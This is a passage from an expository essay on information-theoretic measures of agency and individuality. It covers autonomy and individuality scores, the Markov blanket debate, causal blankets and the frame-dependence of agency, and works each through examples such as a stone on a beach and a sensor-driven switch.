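Another approach looks for systems that determine their own future. Bertschinger, Olbrich and colleagues (2008), in *Autonomy*, proposed to measure a system's autonomy by how much its current state X tells us about its next state X′ when we already know the environment's history. If only the environment's current state E matters, this is

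I(X′;X|E)

Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2020), in *The information theory of individuality*, use this formula as one of three measures. They wanted to identify biological individuals without relying on features such as cell membranes or reproduction, because ant colonies and viruses might also be individuals. In their view, an individual is a collection of parts that carries information from its past into its future, and a system can be more or less of an individual. Their measures are:

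- Organismal individuality, I(X′;X), rewards a system whose own state predicts its future, including any information about the environment that the system has built into itself.
- Colonial individuality, I(X′;X|E), leaves out what the environment would also have told us, but includes synergy between system and environment. Krakauer and colleagues associate it with microbes that regulate themselves through constant interaction with their surroundings.
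- Environmental determination, I(X′;E|X), measures what the environment adds to a prediction from the system's own state.

The first and third measures add up to the information that the system and environment together give about the system's next state. The table shows the measures for four systems with two states each.

| System | Organismal | Colonial | Environmental determination |
|---|---|---|---|
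| Lamp that nobody touches, equally likely to be on or off | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Weathervane in a wind that changes direction at random | 0 bits | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Lamp with a button that reverses its state, pressed at random | 0 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Flower that opens by day and closes by night | 1 bit | 0 bits | 0 bits |

The last row assumes that we don't know whether the record starts during the day or at night. Daylight alone drives the flower, but the flower's previous state predicts its next one, so its organismal individuality is 1 bit and its environmental determination is zero.

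A lighthouse that alternately lights and darkens the sea has the same three values, although here the system drives its environment. Bertschinger and colleagues recognised this ambiguity and recommended conditioning on the environment when the system can't influence it, and leaving the environment out when the system controls it completely. This gives the correct values, zero for the flower and 1 bit for the lighthouse, but we have to know which case applies. If we know how system and environment affect each other, a causal version of their measure resolves the ambiguity, except where there is synergy, as with the button and the lamp.

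Bertschinger and colleagues also applied their measure to gliders in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. A glider is a pattern of five "on" cells that moves diagonally. Because it keeps moving to new cells, no fixed list of variables describes it for long. A similar problem arises with living bodies, which constantly replace their atoms.

### A stone on a beach

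A stone should score low on any measure of agency. Suppose it is equally likely to be in any of 1,024 places on a beach and stays where it is. Its present position then gives log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits of information about its next position, and its organismal and colonial individuality are both 10 bits. If we know from the start where the stone is, its position has no entropy and both measures are zero.

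Both results can describe the same stone. If the probabilities cover one stone over time, its position never varies and the score is zero. If they cover many stones, each in its own place, the score is 10 bits. Anyone calculating a score first has to choose which cases the probabilities cover.

Zero seems the right score for the stone, but the formula gives it for the wrong reason. A body temperature that an animal worked hard to hold constant would also score zero, because the formula gives the same score to perfect regulation and a lack of disturbance.

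The problem is more serious if we treat high self-prediction as sufficient for agency. *ACI#6* defines an object's autonomy as the information its present state has about its own future, and it allows boundaries to be drawn anywhere. It counts an object with considerable autonomy as an individual or an agent, and the permanent loss of autonomy as death. By that definition, the stone is an individual and will probably stay alive longer than any animal on the beach.

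Blankets don't exclude the stone either, because what happens outside it barely affects its interior, so leakage is close to zero. The stone also passes the formal version of Critch's test for decision-making, because "stay as you are" is a decision rule that predicts its behavior well and keeps its boundary intact. Measures that require a response or a benefit do exclude it. The stone's plasticity is zero because its position doesn't depend on what happens around it, and Kolchinsky and Wolpert's scrambling test finds no information that helps it survive.

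Self-prediction also fails to show where a system ends. Krakauer and colleagues consider adding variables to a system one at a time and stopping when its individuality no longer increases. If the added variables are Z, organismal individuality becomes

I(X′,Z′; X,Z) = I(X′;X) + I(Z′;X|X′) + I(X′,Z′; Z|X)

No term on the right can be negative, so adding variables never lowers the score. Two unrelated stones score 20 bits, while each alone scores 10, so the pair counts as a better individual than either stone. The whole beach scores higher still. Krakauer and colleagues prove that adding variables can't lower colonial individuality either, and conclude that finding a precise boundary would require a penalty for size. But with a penalty of half a bit per variable, the program will include only variables that add more than half a bit, so the boundary depends on the chosen penalty.

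*Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems* describes an individual as a subsystem that predicts its own future better than any of its parts does, and that would predict it less well if anything were added. This criterion could identify a boundary around a group of species, but not if organismal individuality is used to measure prediction, because adding a species can't reduce that measure.

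### Does a blanket belong to the world or to the model?

In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues make a more basic objection. They distinguish two uses of the term "Markov blanket". Judea Pearl introduced Markov blankets as a property of Bayesian networks, which makes them part of a scientist's model of a system. In Friston's work and much of the philosophy based on it, a blanket is a real boundary, like a cell membrane, that separates an organism from its surroundings. Bruineberg and colleagues argue that the mathematics supports only the first use. The second requires additional assumptions about reality, and the philosophical conclusions then depend mostly on those assumptions.

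One of the examples Bruineberg and colleagues criticize is a well-known simulation by Friston, in which particles in a "primordial soup" form a clump. Friston drew a network of which particles affected which others, chose the eight most densely connected as the internal states, and found their blanket, which looked like a membrane around them. Bruineberg and colleagues reply that this isn't surprising, since the particles affected each other only at short range. Friston also included the electrochemical forces in his network but left out the mechanical ones without explaining why, and he could find the blanket only after deciding what counted as internal.

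Their other main example is the knee-jerk reflex. In a Bayesian network, the smallest blanket of a variable consists of its direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects. The last group is necessary because knowing an effect can link its causes, as knowing the state of the staircase light links the two switches. For the reflex, the network is:

```
doctor's intention   →  hammer         →  spinal neurons
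patient's intention  →  brain command  →  spinal neurons
spinal neurons       →  leg movement
```

If we take the brain's command as the internal state, its blanket contains the patient's intention, the spinal neurons and the doctor's hammer, which is the other direct cause of the neurons' activity. The hammer is therefore part of the patient's boundary. If we treat the spinal neurons as internal too, the blanket still includes things outside the patient, because it now contains the leg movement and anything else that could move the leg directly, such as a kick from another person.

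We could replace the hammer with the tendon in the blanket by adding the tendon to the network, because the hammer affects the neurons only through the tendon. But this supports Bruineberg and colleagues' argument, since the patient's boundary has moved although the patient hasn't changed. We can always add more detail and find a cause closer to the brain than the one we treated as nearest.

### Causal blankets

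Rosas and colleagues did not write *Causal blankets* as a reply to this critique, but their method answers part of it. Their method calculates the sensory and active variables from data instead of asking a researcher to label them. It starts with a system X and an environment E:

1. Take all possible histories of the system. Put two histories in the same group if they lead to the same predictions about the environment's next state, whatever the environment's own history. The active variable is the group that the system's history belongs to.
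2. Do the same with the environment's histories and the system's next state. This gives the sensory variable.

The two variables together are the causal blanket. If a thermostat also logs humidity, for example, histories that differ only in the log lead to the same predictions about the room, so the log is not part of the active variable. Likewise, the colour of the curtains is not part of the sensory variable, because it makes no difference to what the thermostat does next.

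Rosas and colleagues prove that every division into system and environment has exactly one causal blanket, apart from relabelling. Unlike Friston's, their approach doesn't require the system to be in a steady state. It also allows the system to keep memories that don't currently affect its senses or actions, so the bird's memory of the nut is no longer a problem.

But because every division has a causal blanket, having one doesn't show that the division is a good one. We could take half the thermostat and half the curtains as our system and still find a blanket. Rosas and colleagues therefore also measure how much the blanket leaves out:

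I(X′;E′ | histories of X and E)

This is the information that the next states of the system and environment share even when we know both histories. If we draw the boundary through the middle of a flickering lamp, so that one half belongs to the system and the other to the environment, both halves flicker together at random, and the measure is 1 bit if each new state is a fair coin toss. If the whole lamp is on one side of the boundary, its flicker adds nothing to the measure.

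We can't use the measure to rule out any division of a deterministic world. Once we know the histories, the next states are certain and so share no information. Even half a thermostat grouped with half a curtain therefore gets a perfect score. The stone also passes, whether or not we divide it.

Rosas and colleagues add that causal blankets describe predictive relationships, and can be relied on to show the effects of interventions only if the record includes every relevant variable. With causal blankets, researchers no longer have to label variables arbitrarily as sensory or active, but they still have to choose what to record and where to divide it.

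### Agency relative to a frame

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, by Abel and others, concludes that such choices are unavoidable. It starts from a common definition, on which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has goals and adapts its behaviour to them. The paper argues that we can judge each of these only relative to a choice that the system itself doesn't settle, and it calls the four choices together a reference frame:

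- For the boundary, the physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person using a stick, which we can count as part of the person or as part of the world. In a program that learns by trial and error, we can likewise place the random-number generator inside or outside the agent, and the best policy may depend on where we place it.
- Whether a system is the source of its actions depends on which causal variables we include, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge about their own method.
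- Any behaviour fits some goal, if only because a reward of zero for everything is consistent with all behaviour. To dismiss such goals, we need a further principle, such as a preference for simple explanations.
- Whether a fixed rule like a thermostat's is adaptive depends on whether we count changes in its output or only changes in the rule.

The argument is philosophical, with no formal definition of a frame and no proof. The paper leaves open how to choose between frames, though it mentions Dennett's option of preferring the frame most useful for prediction and explanation.

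*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this makes agency depend on the observer's perspective rather than being an objective feature of a system. It instead sorts systems into three classes by how they process information, and argues that only systems in the highest class can have agency. But its account requires a sensory mechanism that links the environment to the system's internal states, so someone still has to decide what is internal.

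Another problem with the objection is that a quantity can be relative and still objective. A passenger's speed is zero relative to the train and 100 km/h relative to the track, and neither figure is a matter of opinion. But physicists can convert speeds between frames and know which quantities are the same in all frames, while nobody has worked out equivalent rules for agents.

Where we draw an agent's boundary can have a large effect on a score in bits. Suppose the world's switch D is equally likely to be up or down, and a sensor misreads it one time in ten. The agent sets its own switch to match the reading and then sees whether the stairs are lit. We can draw the agent's boundary in at least three places.

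| Parts that count as the agent's | Plasticity | Outward flow | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither the sensor nor the lamp | 1 bit | 0 bits | 0.53 bits |
| The sensor | 0.53 bits | 0.47 bits | 1 bit |
| The sensor and the lamp | 0 bits | 0.47 bits | 1 bit |

In the first row, the agent's observation is the reading, which it copies perfectly. In the second, its observation is D itself, so the misreadings count as its own mistakes. In the third, its action is the light, which comes on only when the sensor is wrong. Because the sensor's errors are unrelated to D, the agent appears to ignore D completely.

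Each figure is correct for its own boundary, but comparing figures from different boundaries can reverse a ranking. Suppose a second agent has a better sensor, which is wrong only one time in twenty. If we count the sensor as part of each agent, the second agent has more plasticity, with 0.71 bits against 0.53. If we leave out the first agent's sensor but include the second's, the first agent has more, with 1 bit against 0.71.
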